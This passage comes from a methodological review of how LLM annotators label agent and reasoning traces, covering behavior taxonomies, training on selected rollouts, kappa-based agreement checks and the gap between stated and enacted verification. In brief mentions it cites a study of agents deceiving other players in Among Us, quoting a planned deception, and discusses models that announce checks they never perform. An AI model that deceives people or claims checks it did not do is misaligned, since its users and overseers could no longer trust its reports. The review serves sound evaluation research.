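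### Categories from papers about agents

None of these lists was designed for agents, which plan, call tools and react to the results over many turns. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a list for agents, called Act-ONOMY, from sentences in which other researchers describe what agents do. They followed grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers develop categories by repeatedly comparing examples.

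The researchers started with 780 sentences from 35 papers and held out 116 sentences from seven of the papers for testing. After they removed irrelevant material, 565 descriptions from 20 papers remained. They based the first draft of the codebook on CoALA, an existing framework for describing language agents. A language model then suggested a category for each description, and six of the researchers accepted, renamed or discarded the suggestions. After several rounds of discussion, they had 10 actions (such as planning, retrieval and reflecting), 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories.

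The final codebook keeps only 158 of the 565 descriptions as evidence, or about 1.3 per leaf, and some sub-actions have none. The top level is therefore much better supported than the bottom one. A paper's description of an agent can also differ from what the agent did. For example, the source sentence "the planner accurately interprets user intent" may describe what the designers wanted.

Gao and colleagues then applied the categories to real traces. In one failed software repair, the labels identified a sequence in which the agent wrote that testing would be prudent, noted that it could not run the server, and submitted its change anyway. A codebook with only Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviors has no label for this sequence. Gao and colleagues found the pattern in 4 of 16 failed traces and 1 of 16 successful ones, too few to conclude that it is more common in failures.

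### Behaviors from successful searches

*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) studies which behaviors help a model answer questions by searching the web. At each step, the model reasons and then searches, answers or summarizes its history.

They ran a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a weak one, Qwen3-1.7B, on the same questions. From those that Gemini answered correctly and Qwen did not, they picked 500 at random, which gave 500 pairs of one successful and one failed trace. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each pair, knowing which attempt had succeeded, and explained the difference. It then extracted the behaviors that, according to its explanation, had led to success. Gemini 2.5 Pro merged the results into a short list, and the researchers checked by hand that the behaviors recurred in successful traces. There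 were four:

- **Information verification:** confirming facts across several sources, and citing evidence for conclusions.
- **Authority evaluation:** noticing that sources conflict, and giving more weight to reliable ones.
- **Adaptive search:** narrowing or broadening a query in response to earlier results.
- **Error recovery:** acknowledging a mistake or a failed search and changing course.

The definitions are broad and overlap. Widening a query after an empty result, for example, could count as both adaptive search and error recovery. The paper's example of a labeled trace doesn't help settle such cases. The question in the trace is about a clinical trial on acne, but the passage labeled information verification is about a quotation from an article, and the one labeled authority evaluation is about a database of invasive species.

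Jin and colleagues then used the labels to choose training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced ten rollouts for each training question, and a language model judged whether each behavior was present. In a method they call behavior priming, they kept the rollouts with all four behaviors, fine-tuned a small model on them, and then trained it with 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

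For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on random Gemini rollouts or on rollouts with correct answers, and trained one copy with reinforcement learning alone. Each fine-tuning set for the web tasks had about 20,000 steps. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's average score, in percent, on three web benchmarks.

| Rollouts for fine-tuning | Correct answers | Average steps | Score after fine-tuning | Score after reinforcement learning |
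|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| random | 40.0% | 4.6 | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| correct answers only | 100% | 3.9 | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| all four behaviors | 49.8% | 6.8 | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| all four behaviors, wrong answers only | 0% | 7.6 | 9.3 | 23.5 |
| all four behaviors, correct answers only | 100% | 5.9 | 11.3 | 23.6 |

Priming raised the final score from 13.9 to 22.3, but random Gemini rollouts had already raised it to 18.4, so more than half of the gain did not depend on selecting for behaviors. The lead over the set with only correct answers was small, at 22.3 against 20.0. On GAIA, one of the three benchmarks, it was 22 correct answers against 18, out of 103 questions. The paper gives no margins of error. Priming also helped Llama-3.2-3B, whose web score rose from 14.5 with reinforcement learning alone to 19.9. On seven benchmarks of questions that require combining several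 facts, priming beat reinforcement learning alone by about four points for each model.

### Are labels from successful traces circular?

These four behaviors are on the list because a model used them to explain why some rollouts succeeded and others failed. We should therefore expect them to correlate with success, so a correlation is weak evidence that they help. Jin and colleagues report a strong correlation across four models and three benchmarks, with the models that showed the behaviors more often also scoring higher. But two of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-1.7B, had supplied the original pairs of rollouts.

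Another weakness is that every success in the pairs came from Gemini and every failure from Qwen, so anything typical of Gemini's writing could look like a cause of success. If Gemini tends to mention official sources and Qwen doesn't, "authority evaluation" will separate the pairs whether or not it improves the answers. Having Gemini explain its own successes makes this problem worse. Pairs of successful and failed rollouts from the same model would have been a better basis for the definitions.

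Jin and colleagues took rollouts that showed all four behaviors and made one set with only wrong answers and another with only correct answers. After reinforcement learning, the model that had learned from wrong answers scored 23.5, and the one that had learned from correct answers scored 23.6 (see the table). If the labels were useful only for finding correct rollouts, the first model should have scored much lower. This result matches what Gandhi and colleagues found with wrong solutions on Countdown. The behavior labels aren't used to compute the final scores, because a separate judge compares each answer with a reference answer.

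I find this convincing against the claim that the labels merely stand in for correct answers.

This comparison does not show that the behaviors produced the gain. The rollouts with all four behaviors were longer, averaging 5.9 to 7.6 steps against 3.9 for the set with only correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues controlled for length, but Jin and colleagues did not train on long rollouts that lacked the behaviors. Selecting for error recovery may also favor harder questions, since a model must make an error before it can recover from one.

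A smaller experiment compared selection rules, using 10,000 steps for each. Selecting for information verification alone gave a final score of 17.4, and selecting for all four behaviors gave 19.7. But 71.7% of the random rollouts already contained information verification, so selecting for it changed the data relatively little.

Two other results show that the labeled behaviors and success don't always increase together. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen's score on the benchmark WebWalkerQA rose from 15.3% to 26.1%, while the share of rollouts with error recovery fell from 39.7% to 11.2% and the share with authority evaluation fell from 18.1% to 9.8%. The model may have made fewer errors that needed recovery. Jin and colleagues also tried adding 0.1 to the reward for each behavior present. Error recovery rose to 86.5% and information verification rose from 28.3% to 67.3%, but the GAIA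 score was 7.8%, below the result without the bonus. So a rise in these labels during training does not by itself show that the model is getting better at searching.

### Tests that a taxonomy can fail

A taxonomy is *saturated* when new material no longer produces new categories. Halim and colleagues came close, finding one new action in 425 traces. Gao and colleagues found no new actions in their held-out sentences and only minor variations among the sub-actions, but they did not expect the leaf categories to be complete.

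Saturation is easy to reach with broad categories, because almost anything an agent does will fit under "reasoning" or "executing". Gao and colleagues' held-out sentences also came from papers, so the test provides little evidence about behaviors in traces that no paper has described. A more demanding test is to give the annotator a "none of these" option, as Chen and colleagues' sentence-labeling prompt does, and report how often the annotator chooses it. If that share grows during training, the agent may be developing behaviors that the codebook doesn't cover.

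Held-out labeling tests whether the written descriptions are enough to sort passages that weren't used to write them. Lee and colleagues gave three language models each operator's name, description and 12 typical openings, and all three sorted 350 new passages far better than chance. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had also helped set the number of operators, so its result is less independent than the other two.

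Belkhiter and colleagues checked whether their labels had any consistent relation to the text. They trained small classifiers to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's labels, then repeated the training with the labels shuffled. The classifiers learned the real labels reasonably well and failed almost completely on the shuffled ones. This rules out arbitrary labeling, but any consistent rule would pass this test, even one that marked every step containing "wait" as verification.

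It is harder to judge whether definitions transfer to another domain. Belkhiter and colleagues' classifiers also worked on traces from other models and subjects, but GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels there too. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini applies the 13 types consistently, but not whether a list based on math problems suits the new subjects. A definition can also remain valid in a new domain but be of little use because the behavior is rare there. In Jin and colleagues' random Gemini rollouts, error recovery appeared in 36.2% of the web tasks but only 4.3% of the questions that required combining facts. With 100 rollouts per checkpoint, a curve of error recovery on those questions would rest on about four cases per point.

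The annotator model may also ignore the definition and rely on its own idea of what "verification" or "backtracking" means. None of these studies tests this directly, but a simple test would be to keep the label's name and change its definition. Researchers could try this on Lee and colleagues' 1,294 backtracking events. Nearly all of them should count if the prompt defines backtracking as any return to an earlier step, but only about 21 should, going by Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgments, if it requires the model to abandon its strategy. An annotator that reports similar numbers under both definitions is not following either one closely.

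The reverse test keeps the definition but replaces the name with a neutral one, such as "behavior K", much as Chen and colleagues disguised the names of their models. If the counts change, the annotator was relying partly on the name, and a more careful definition may not improve its labels much.

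## How often are the labels checked against humans, and how well do they agree?

A human check can be as informal as reading a few labeled traces. Zeng and colleagues did this with responses that GPT-4o had labeled, and Jin and colleagues confirmed by hand that their four behaviors recurred in successful traces. This can expose obvious mistakes, but it doesn't produce an error rate. To measure agreement, people have to label the same items as the annotator model, ideally without seeing its labels, and then compare the two sets of labels.

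Five papers from 2026 report comparisons between model and human labels. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used model labels to look for lasting differences in how models behave as agents. Its labels come from Act-ONOMY, a codebook by Gao and colleagues, who ran their own human checks. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on tasks with checkable answers and labeled both the errors in failed attempts and the function of each step. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labeled deception by agents playing Among Us, a game in which hidden "imposters" try to kill the other players without being identified. *LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) labeled failures such as stopping too early in agents that operate a desktop computer.

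| Paper | What the annotator model labeled | What people checked | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 947,383 steps | 56 steps | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | 100 traces from each of three agents | 36 quotes (model against human), 90 quotes (human against human) | not stated for the 36, 2 for the 90 |
| Zhou and colleagues, error labels | 2,857 incorrect attempts | 42 attempts | 2 |
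| Zhou and colleagues, step labels | every step in 2,751 traces | 120 steps, 60 of them with the model's labels hidden | 3 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 768 matches | 48 matches | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | traces of five agents on 369 tasks | 185 traces | 2 |

All five papers report a human check, so they provide examples of such checks but can't show how common they are. The entry for Ahn and colleagues is uncertain because their appendix describes two people annotating all 48 matches but also mentions a ten-match subset for which the second person's labels are available.

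The share of the material that people checked varies widely. It was a tenth of the tasks in Li and colleagues' study and about one step in 17,000 in Zhao and colleagues' study. A small share can still give a precise estimate of agreement, because precision depends on how many items people check, and especially on how many of those items contain the behavior.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Two annotators often agree by luck, especially about a rare behavior, because both leave most items unlabeled. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

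κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same labeling rate but placed the labels at random. If one annotator marks a share *a* of the items and the other marks a share *b*, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

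If two people each mark 50 of 100 traces as containing verification and agree on 90 traces, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. If each marks only 6 traces and they again agree on 90, chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.8872 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11.

The difference comes from the counts. In the second example, the two people disagreed on ten traces, so each must have marked five that the other did not, which leaves one trace that both marked. The other 89 agreements are on traces that neither marked, and they show almost nothing about whether the two people recognize the same behavior.

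Two of the five papers report similar raw agreement between annotators but very different kappas. Li and colleagues' two annotators agreed on whether any control failure was present in 87.6% of traces, with a kappa of 0.751. Zhou and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 86.8% of their decisions about errors, with a kappa of 0.472. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement in the first case and 75% in the second. Chance agreement is higher in the second case because most of the error labels apply to few attempts.

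Kappa doesn't distinguish missed instances from false labels, so correcting a trend for labeling errors still requires sensitivity and specificity. Kappa can also be lower for a rare behavior than for a common one, even when the annotators are equally careful with both, so a fixed threshold for "good" agreement can be misleading.

### 56 steps for 1.86 million labels

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, as the annotator. It read one step at a time, with the eight preceding steps as context. From each step it copied up to three short quotes and assigned each to one of Act-ONOMY's ten action groups and then to a sub-action. They constrained the output so that every category came from the codebook and every quote appeared in the step. The model produced 1,862,737 labels.

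One person labeled 56 of these steps, from eight traces. The person marked 131 passages and the model marked 140, but the labels themselves matched much less well than these totals. The table shows how many steps contained each action group according to the person and the model. The paper reports these counts and the kappas, from which the number of steps that both marked can be calculated.

| Action group | Person | Model | Both | Kappa |
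|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | 41 | 34 | 28 | 0.25 |
| Grounding | 16 | 23 | 8 | 0.11 |
| Memory | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Evaluate | 7 | 9 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Reflection | 6 | 2 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Deciding | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Evaluate covers judging quality or correctness, so it is the group closest to verification. The person and the model had no Evaluate steps in common, which can be worked out from the published kappa of −0.16. Of the 56 steps, one annotator marked 7 and the other marked 9. If *x* is the number that both marked, they agree on *x* positive steps and 56 − 7 − 9 + *x* = 40 + *x* negative ones, so p_o = (40 + 2*x*) / 56. Chance agreement is (7 × 9 + 49 × 47) / 56² = 0.754. When *x* is 0, p_o is 0.714 and kappa is −0.16, as published. Even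 one shared step would raise kappa to −0.02.

The same is true of Reflection, which covers steps where an agent examines its own process. No overlap gives the published −0.06, while one shared step would have given 0.21. The overlaps in the table add up to 52. The person marked 117 combinations of step and group, and the model marked 116. That gives an F1 score, a measure of overlap between two sets of labels, of 2 × 52 / (117 + 116) = 0.45, which matches the published score.

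The model marked some groups more often than the person did and others less often. It marked Planning in 22 steps, twice as many as the person, who agreed with only 7 of them. It marked Retrieval in 5 steps, 4 of which were among the person's 11. It never marked Memory, which the person marked in 13 steps. This last gap looks more like two different readings of the definition than carelessness, but with only one person's labels, we can't tell whose reading was unusual.

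Zhao and colleagues also report a pooled kappa of 0.30 over all 560 combinations of step and group. This makes agreement look better than the kappas for individual labels do, since the nine that are defined average 0.13. An annotator can raise the pooled kappa just by knowing which labels are common. A script that marked every step as Executing and nothing else would match the person on 469 of the 560 decisions and have a pooled kappa of 0.39. That is higher than the annotator model's, even though the script would not read the steps and would have a kappa of 0 for every label that occurs.

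A sample of 56 steps is too small to prove that the 1.86 million labels are worthless. If the model had assigned its nine Evaluate labels at random, it would have missed all seven of the steps the person labeled Evaluate about 27% of the time. For Reflection, the chance of missing all of the person's steps is about 80%. The negative kappas are therefore not evidence that the model does worse than guessing.

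The model's sensitivity is just as uncertain. The model found none of the 7 steps that the person labeled Evaluate, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0 to 41%. The true interval is probably wider, because steps from the same trace tend to be similar. At the rate this person used Evaluate, someone would have to label about 400 steps to find 50 examples.

### Reliable averages of doubtful labels

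The same paper reports excellent reliability for features built from these labels. Zhao and colleagues grouped the traces by model and task, split each group randomly in half, and compared the averages of the two halves. The *split-half reliability*, corrected for the smaller samples, is close to 1 if the halves rank the groups in nearly the same way. The share of labels that were Reflection scored 0.90, and the kappa for that label was −0.06. The shares of Reasoning and Planning both scored 0.96, with kappas of 0.14 and 0.22.

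Split-half reliability and kappa can differ without contradiction because they measure different things. Suppose an annotator labels every "let me look at this again" as Reflection, and one model writes this in 30% of its steps and another in 5%. Any random half of the traces will show roughly the same 30% and 5%, so split-half reliability will be high even if the sentence is only a stock phrase and neither model is reflecting.

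The human check is too small to support a better argument for the features, which is that averaging can cancel errors. If the annotator makes mistakes at the same rate for every model, the average over many traces could still rank the models correctly, even though many individual labels are wrong. The eight checked traces cover at most eight of the study's 80 models, with about one trace for each, so they can't show whether the error rate is the same across models.

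The problem affects only part of the paper's results. Of its six behavioral factors, only "planful" and "deliberate" use these labels, while the other four come from word counts by a separate program. Planfulness is the only factor that correlates positively with task success, at 0.38, but this may not mean that planning helps agents succeed, because the person rejected the Planning label in 15 of 22 steps. Six of the 31 action-based features that passed the paper's tests involve Evaluate or Reflection, labels the person rejected in every step checked.

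### Finding a behavior and naming it

The other four papers report much better agreement.

| Labels | Human–human kappa | Model–human kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| Gao and colleagues, 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Gao and colleagues, 120 leaf categories | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 17 error labels | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 6 step labels, model's labels hidden | 0.47 | 0.64 |
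| Ahn and colleagues, 23 kinds of deception | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues, any control failure | 0.75 | 0.63 and 0.64 |

Gao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used the ten actions of Act-ONOMY, so their results are the most useful to compare. Gao and colleagues tested three annotator models on 36 quotes from traces. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each chose the same action as a human for 30 quotes, and Claude Opus 5 did for 26.

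Much of the gap between these results and the pooled 0.30 probably comes from the difference in task. An annotator who is given a quote only has to name the behavior in it, while one who is given a whole step first has to notice that a passage contains a behavior. Suppose two annotators each mark ten passages, have six in common, and give five of those six the same label. They agree on 83% of the passages they both marked, but on only 36% (5 of 14) of the passages that at least one of them marked.

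Those numbers are invented, but the published ones are similar. Two of Gao and colleagues' models matched the human label on 83% of quotes. In Zhao and colleagues' check, the person's and the model's sets of action groups for a step overlapped by 0.36 on average. Plotting how often a behavior occurs requires the annotator to find it as well as name it, so a kappa on matched quotes is too optimistic for that purpose.

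The two papers differ in more than the task. Gao and colleagues used stronger annotator models and gave them a library of ambiguous cases that people had decided. Their kappa also measures agreement on a choice among ten actions, while Zhao and colleagues' measures agreement on yes-or-no decisions about each action. A fair test would have the same annotator label the same traces twice, once with the passages marked and once without.

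Ahn and colleagues show that one annotator can sometimes both find and label behaviors well. Qwen3.6-27B read whole game logs, found and labeled each deceptive act, and reached a kappa of 0.71 against a human annotator. (The main text once calls this figure Spearman's rho, a rank correlation, but the appendix identifies it as kappa.) However, the logs were unusually helpful because they include private notes in which the agents describe their intentions, such as "I will fake a mission to blend in and avoid suspicion." Models seldom state so plainly that they are checking a calculation.

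The human annotators in this study also had an advantage, because they were the game's main developers and had developed the 23 categories from the same 48 matches they used to measure agreement. A doctoral student who didn't know the categories annotated five of the matches from scratch, and the resulting scheme reproduced 8 of the 23 exactly. Another 11 corresponded to broader or partly overlapping categories in the student's scheme, and four had no counterpart. This comparison tests the categories, not the annotator model's accuracy, but it suggests that two outsiders might agree less than the developers did.

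Qwen3.6-27B was also the best of five candidates on these 48 matches, where the others had kappas between 0.55 and 0.68. Choosing the best model and reporting its score on the same data tends to inflate that score. In two additional matches, where the agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B instead of GPT-4.1-mini, its kappa was 0.62, although the two people agreed slightly more than before, at 0.83. The kappa for GPT-5.4, another candidate, fell from 0.61 to 0.32. Two matches are a small sample, but the drops suggest that agreement measured on one model's traces may not hold for another's.

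### Coarse labels and fine labels

Agreement also falls as the categories get narrower. When Gao and colleagues compared human annotators on 90 quotes, the annotators chose the same action 86% of the time, the same sub-action 48% and the same leaf category 30%. The annotator models did no better with the leaf categories, matching a human on 11 to 13 of 36 quotes. The models agreed with one another much more often, but this doesn't show that their labels are correct.

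This matters for Gao and colleagues' finding about agents that submit a change without testing it, because they identify this pattern using leaf categories. A reader can confirm the pattern in a particular trace by reading the quotes. The difference in its frequency between failed and successful traces is harder to trust, because two people would often choose different leaf labels. Gao and colleagues say that their checks support comparisons of actions and that finer uses need more validation.

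Li and colleagues' headline agreement figures are for their coarsest label, ANY, which means that a trace contains at least one of five kinds of control failure. If one annotator thinks an agent stopped too early and another thinks it was stuck in a loop, they agree about ANY but disagree about both specific labels. The kappa of 0.75 therefore supports the paper's overall comparison, in which the new system had control failures in 41.7% of traces against an average of 63.7% for four other systems, but it doesn't show that annotators agree about which failure occurred.

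Li and colleagues, who built two of the five agents they compared, hid from the annotators which agent had produced each trace. An annotator who recognized the team's own agents could have judged them more kindly without meaning to. Hiding the checkpoint would make sense for training curves too, because someone who knows that a trace comes from a late checkpoint may expect to find more verification in it.

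Clearer definitions can help too. Gao and colleagues measured this while finishing their codebook. Two of them labeled 15 sentences from papers about agents and reached a kappa of 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They discussed their disagreements for only about an hour and a half, added rules for borderline cases, and then labeled 20 new sentences independently. The kappas rose to 0.87 and 0.72, though the size of the improvement is uncertain with so few sentences.

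The improvement did not fully carry over to real traces. Human agreement on sub-actions was 0.72 for the sentences from papers but 0.44 for the 90 quotes, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.56. A sentence saying that an agent "decomposes the task into a sequence of subgoals" already contains an interpretation of the behavior, whereas annotators usually have to interpret an agent's own text themselves. So a codebook that works on descriptions of behavior still has to be tested on the traces it will be used to label.

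### When people disagree with each other

An annotator model's kappa against people can be higher than the kappa between people, as it is in three rows of the table above. For Gao and colleagues' sub-actions, the two figures come from different sets of quotes, so they are only loosely comparable. In *AlphaDiana*, both figures come from the same items, so the difference there needs another explanation.

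On a yes-or-no label, a model can match both of two human annotators when they agree, but only one when they disagree. If they agree on a share *h* of the items, the model's average agreement with them can't exceed (1 + *h*) / 2. Zhou and colleagues' annotators agreed on 86.8% of decisions about errors, so the maximum was 93.4%. The annotator model, GPT-5.6-sol, averaged 88.0%, slightly above the humans' agreement with each other but below the maximum.

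The check covered 42 attempts and 17 labels, or 714 decisions. The two people agreed on 620 of these. GPT-5.6-sol agreed with the first person on 84.5% of all decisions and with the second on 91.5%. These published percentages imply that it matched the shared answer in 581 of the 620 cases and agreed with the second person in 72 of the 94 cases where the two people disagreed. Its labels were therefore much closer to the second person's reading of the definitions than to the first's.

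The higher kappa could mean that the model and the second person both applied the definitions more carefully, or that they shared a misunderstanding. Agreement figures alone can't show which explanation is right, but a third person could review the 94 disputed decisions and decide which answer the codebook supports.

The kappas for these error labels are also pooled over all 17 labels, so, as with Zhao and colleagues' 0.30, an annotator who knew only which errors were frequent would get some credit for that. Some errors were very common. GPT-5.6-sol found a reasoning error in 83.2% of the full set of incorrect attempts and repetitive cycles in 67.1%. But Zhou and colleagues handled the uncertainty well. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole problems, which keeps related decisions together, and got 0.47 to 0.60 for the model and 0.39 to 0.55 for the two people.

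A model's measured agreement with humans can depend on whether its labels are compared with each person's labels or with the majority label. In one paper's check of step labels, three people sorted 60 fixed passages into six categories, including verification, without seeing the model's answers. Pairs of people agreed on 63.2% of the passages on average. GPT-5.6-sol agreed with individual people on 76.0% and with the majority on 90.9%. Only the 90.9% figure appears in the paper's main text.

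The majority label is a reasonable reference because it removes some individual mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them are right about 90% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues could use only the 55 passages that had a majority label, and the five without one are presumably among the hardest. The model disagreed with the majority on five of the 55, which were also borderline cases, involving reasoning, planning, verification and finalization. Since they used this sample to calibrate the annotation instructions, agreement might be somewhat lower on a new sample.

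For a training curve, the 63.2% may be the most important of the three numbers. It means that two people working alone from the same instructions would often have labeled the traces differently. A small rise in verification could then depend on whose labels the researchers used. Labeling more traces would not solve this, because the two people would still apply the definition differently.

### Labels that people have already seen

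People work faster when they correct a model's labels than when they label from scratch, but they risk *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen. Suppose a person working independently would choose the model's label for 70% of steps. If this person accepts the suggestion without much thought 40% of the time, measured agreement rises to 82% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), even though neither the model nor the person has improved.

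Adding a second reviewer doesn't solve the problem of mistaken suggestions being accepted if both reviewers see the same ones. They will tend to accept the same mistakes, which raises their agreement with each other as well as with the suggestions. High agreement between reviewers then looks like evidence of a clear codebook when it partly reflects the suggestions they both saw.

Reviewing a model's draft labels can also hide behaviors the model missed. Suppose 40 traces contain verification, and the model labels 32 of them correctly but also wrongly labels 6 others. A person who reviews only the 38 labeled traces will confirm 32 of them, or 84%, and will never see the 8 that the model missed. This review measures how many of the model's labels are correct, but measuring its sensitivity requires sampling unlabeled traces too.

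Zhou and colleagues collected some evidence on anchoring, but it is inconclusive. Their three annotators sorted a second set of 60 passages, this time with the model's label visible and the option to change it. Average agreement with the model fell from 76.0% to 67.2%, and the model's agreement with the majority fell from 90.9% to 73.2%, although anchoring should have raised both. Agreement between the annotators rose slightly, from 63.2% to 67.7%.

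These annotators didn't accept every suggestion, but the suggestions may still have influenced them. The two sets contained different passages, and the second may have been harder for the model, so agreement could have been even lower than 67.2% without the suggestions. We can't tell without knowing how people would have labeled those passages on their own.

A better experiment would give the same passages to different people and randomly choose who sees the model's label. It could also include a few deliberately wrong labels. If people who see a wrong label choose it more often than people who don't, the difference directly measures anchoring.

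## Does a "verification" label mean that anything was checked?

Two people can agree that a passage is verification even though the model checked nothing. A sentence like "Let me double-check that" is easy to agree on, so a codebook that counts it as verification may produce high kappas whether or not the model then redid the calculation.

A *stated check* is a passage in which the model writes that it is checking. An *enacted check* is a passage or tool call in which the model recomputes or tests a result. A passage can be either, both or neither. In the invented examples below, the model is solving 3x + 7 = 25 and has already found x = 6.

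| Stated? | Enacted? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Let me check: 3 × 6 + 7 = 18 + 7 = 25. Correct. |
| yes | no | Let me double-check. Yes, x = 6 is right. |
| no | yes | With x = 6 the left side is 18 + 7 = 25, the same as the right side. |
| no | no | So the answer is 6. |

A keyword script that searches for "check" finds the two passages that state a check, while an annotator following the definition of verification should find the two that perform one. Only one passage is in both pairs.

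Both terms describe only whether the work appears in the text of the trace. A model computes a great deal that it never writes down, so it may have redone the calculation internally even if it writes only "Yes, x = 6 is right." A written substitution may also have no influence on the answer. Testing whether a check mattered requires an intervention, such as deleting it and letting the model continue.

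The distinction can change the direction of a trend. Suppose researchers sort 100 traces from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one:

| Checks in the trace | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| stated and enacted | 20 | 25 |
| stated only | 10 | 40 |
| enacted only | 15 | 5 |
| neither | 55 | 30 |

Stated checks rise from 30 traces to 65, while enacted checks fall from 35 to 30. An annotator that accepts either kind as verification reports a rise from 45 to 70. A single "verification" curve would therefore hide the slight drop in checks the model actually performs.

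### Rules an annotator can apply

An annotator can separate the two kinds by answering three questions, in order, about any passage that looks like a check:

1. **Is there an earlier result?** The annotator has to quote it. If the passage produces a value for the first time, it is ordinary forward reasoning, whatever words introduce it.
2. **Does the passage recompute or test that result?** The annotator quotes the operation, which might be a substitution, a second derivation or a comparison with a condition in the problem. "Yes, that's right" contains no operation.
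3. **Could the test have failed?** The annotator names an outcome that would have counted against the result. For x = 6, that is any value of 3x + 7 other than 25.

The passage counts as an enacted check only if all three answers are yes. Whether the model announces the check is a separate yes-or-no question.

Whether a test could have failed is the hardest of these to judge, because a test may catch one kind of mistake and not another. Suppose the original equation was 3x + 7 = 52 and the model copied it as 3x + 7 = 25. Substituting its solution, x = 6, into the copied equation gives 25, so the check passes. This check could have caught an algebra mistake but not the copying error, which the model would find only by rereading the original problem. Repeating a calculation has a similar weakness, because a model that wrote 7 × 8 = 54 once may well write it again.

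A workable rule is to count a passage as verification if it could have exposed some plausible error in the result, even if it wouldn't catch every mistake. This rule excludes a passage in which a model "confirms" x = 6 by noting that 6 equals 6.

### Four solutions from SimpleRL-Zoo

Zeng and colleagues print whole responses as examples of the behaviors they tracked, so a reader can apply these rules to them. Of the two examples of verification by the trained DeepSeek-Math-7B, one fails the first question outright and the other passes only on a generous reading.

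The first example asks for the angle between two lines in space. The model finds a direction vector for each line, (3, 2, −6) and (2, −12, −3). It computes their dot product as 6 − 24 + 18 = 0 and their lengths as 7 and √157, so the cosine is 0 and the angle is 90 degrees. According to the caption, this involves "recalculating intermediate results such as the dot product and magnitudes". But the model calculates the dot product and each length only once, as steps toward the answer. An actual check would have been to substitute (2, −12, −3) into the second line's equation, 6x = −y = −4z, and confirm that all three parts equal 12.

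The other example involves a sequence y₁, y₂, y₃, … that depends on a starting integer *a*. The task is to find the largest *k* for which some *a* makes the first *k* terms all prime. The model finds that *a* = 2 gives y₁ = 3, which is prime. It then writes "Let's check" before computing y₂ = 31, which is also prime, and again before computing y₃ = 2,047, which is 23 × 89. It answers *k* = 2.

"Let's check" here introduces the first numerical values of y₂ and y₃. Arguably, *a* = 2 is an earlier candidate that the model is testing against the condition that the numbers be prime, so a codebook should state whether trying out a candidate counts as verification. On either reading, the model never tests its conclusion that no other *a* does better. It could at least have tried *a* = 3, which gives 7, 127 and 32,767. The last is divisible by 7, so *k* would again be 2.

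A response from the trained Mistral-Small-24B is a much clearer case of verification, because the model tests a candidate solution. It has to find two numbers, *a* and *b*, that satisfy two equations. It tries *b* = 0, which by the first equation makes *a* = −3/2. It substitutes both values into the second equation, gets 9/4 instead of the required 0, and rejects *b* = 0.

In the fourth response, DeepSeek-Math-7B runs a check and then ignores the result. The problem describes three consecutive multiples of 3 with average *a* and four consecutive multiples of 4 with average *a* + 27, where the smallest and largest of the seven numbers average 42. The model correctly finds *a* = 27 but lists the multiples of 4 as 16, 20, 24 and 28 instead of 48, 52, 56 and 60. When it checks the average of the smallest and largest numbers, it gets 23, not 42. It tries again with 24 and 30, gets 27, writes that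 this is *a*, and answers 27.

The check exposed a mistake, but the model neither found it nor resolved the contradiction. Its answer was correct only because it had worked out *a* before the error. Both this check and Mistral's rejection of *b* = 0 would be labeled "verification", so it is useful to record separately whether a failed check led to a revision.

These examples are hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate the error rate of GPT-4o, the annotator model. But if GPT-4o often labels ordinary calculation as verification, its verification curve will rise even when a model has only learned to write out solutions. This is the same problem already raised for Mistral-Small-24B.

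The angle problem also weakens part of the paper's case against keywords. Zeng and colleagues cite it as evidence that keyword counts miss verification, but a keyword script that found no check in that response would have been right. A response they label as enumeration is a better example. In it, the same model multiplies out (5x − 8)(2x + 3) and recovers the original expression, 10x² − x − 24, which is an enacted check by any of the rules above.

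### Checks that leave the answer unchanged

Another way to study checks is to ask whether they change the answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this with 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line of a trace that contained a candidate answer, and a rule-based program graded each candidate. The researchers call the text between two successive candidates a reflection and classify it by what happened to the answer:

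| Earlier candidate | Next candidate | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | confirmatory |
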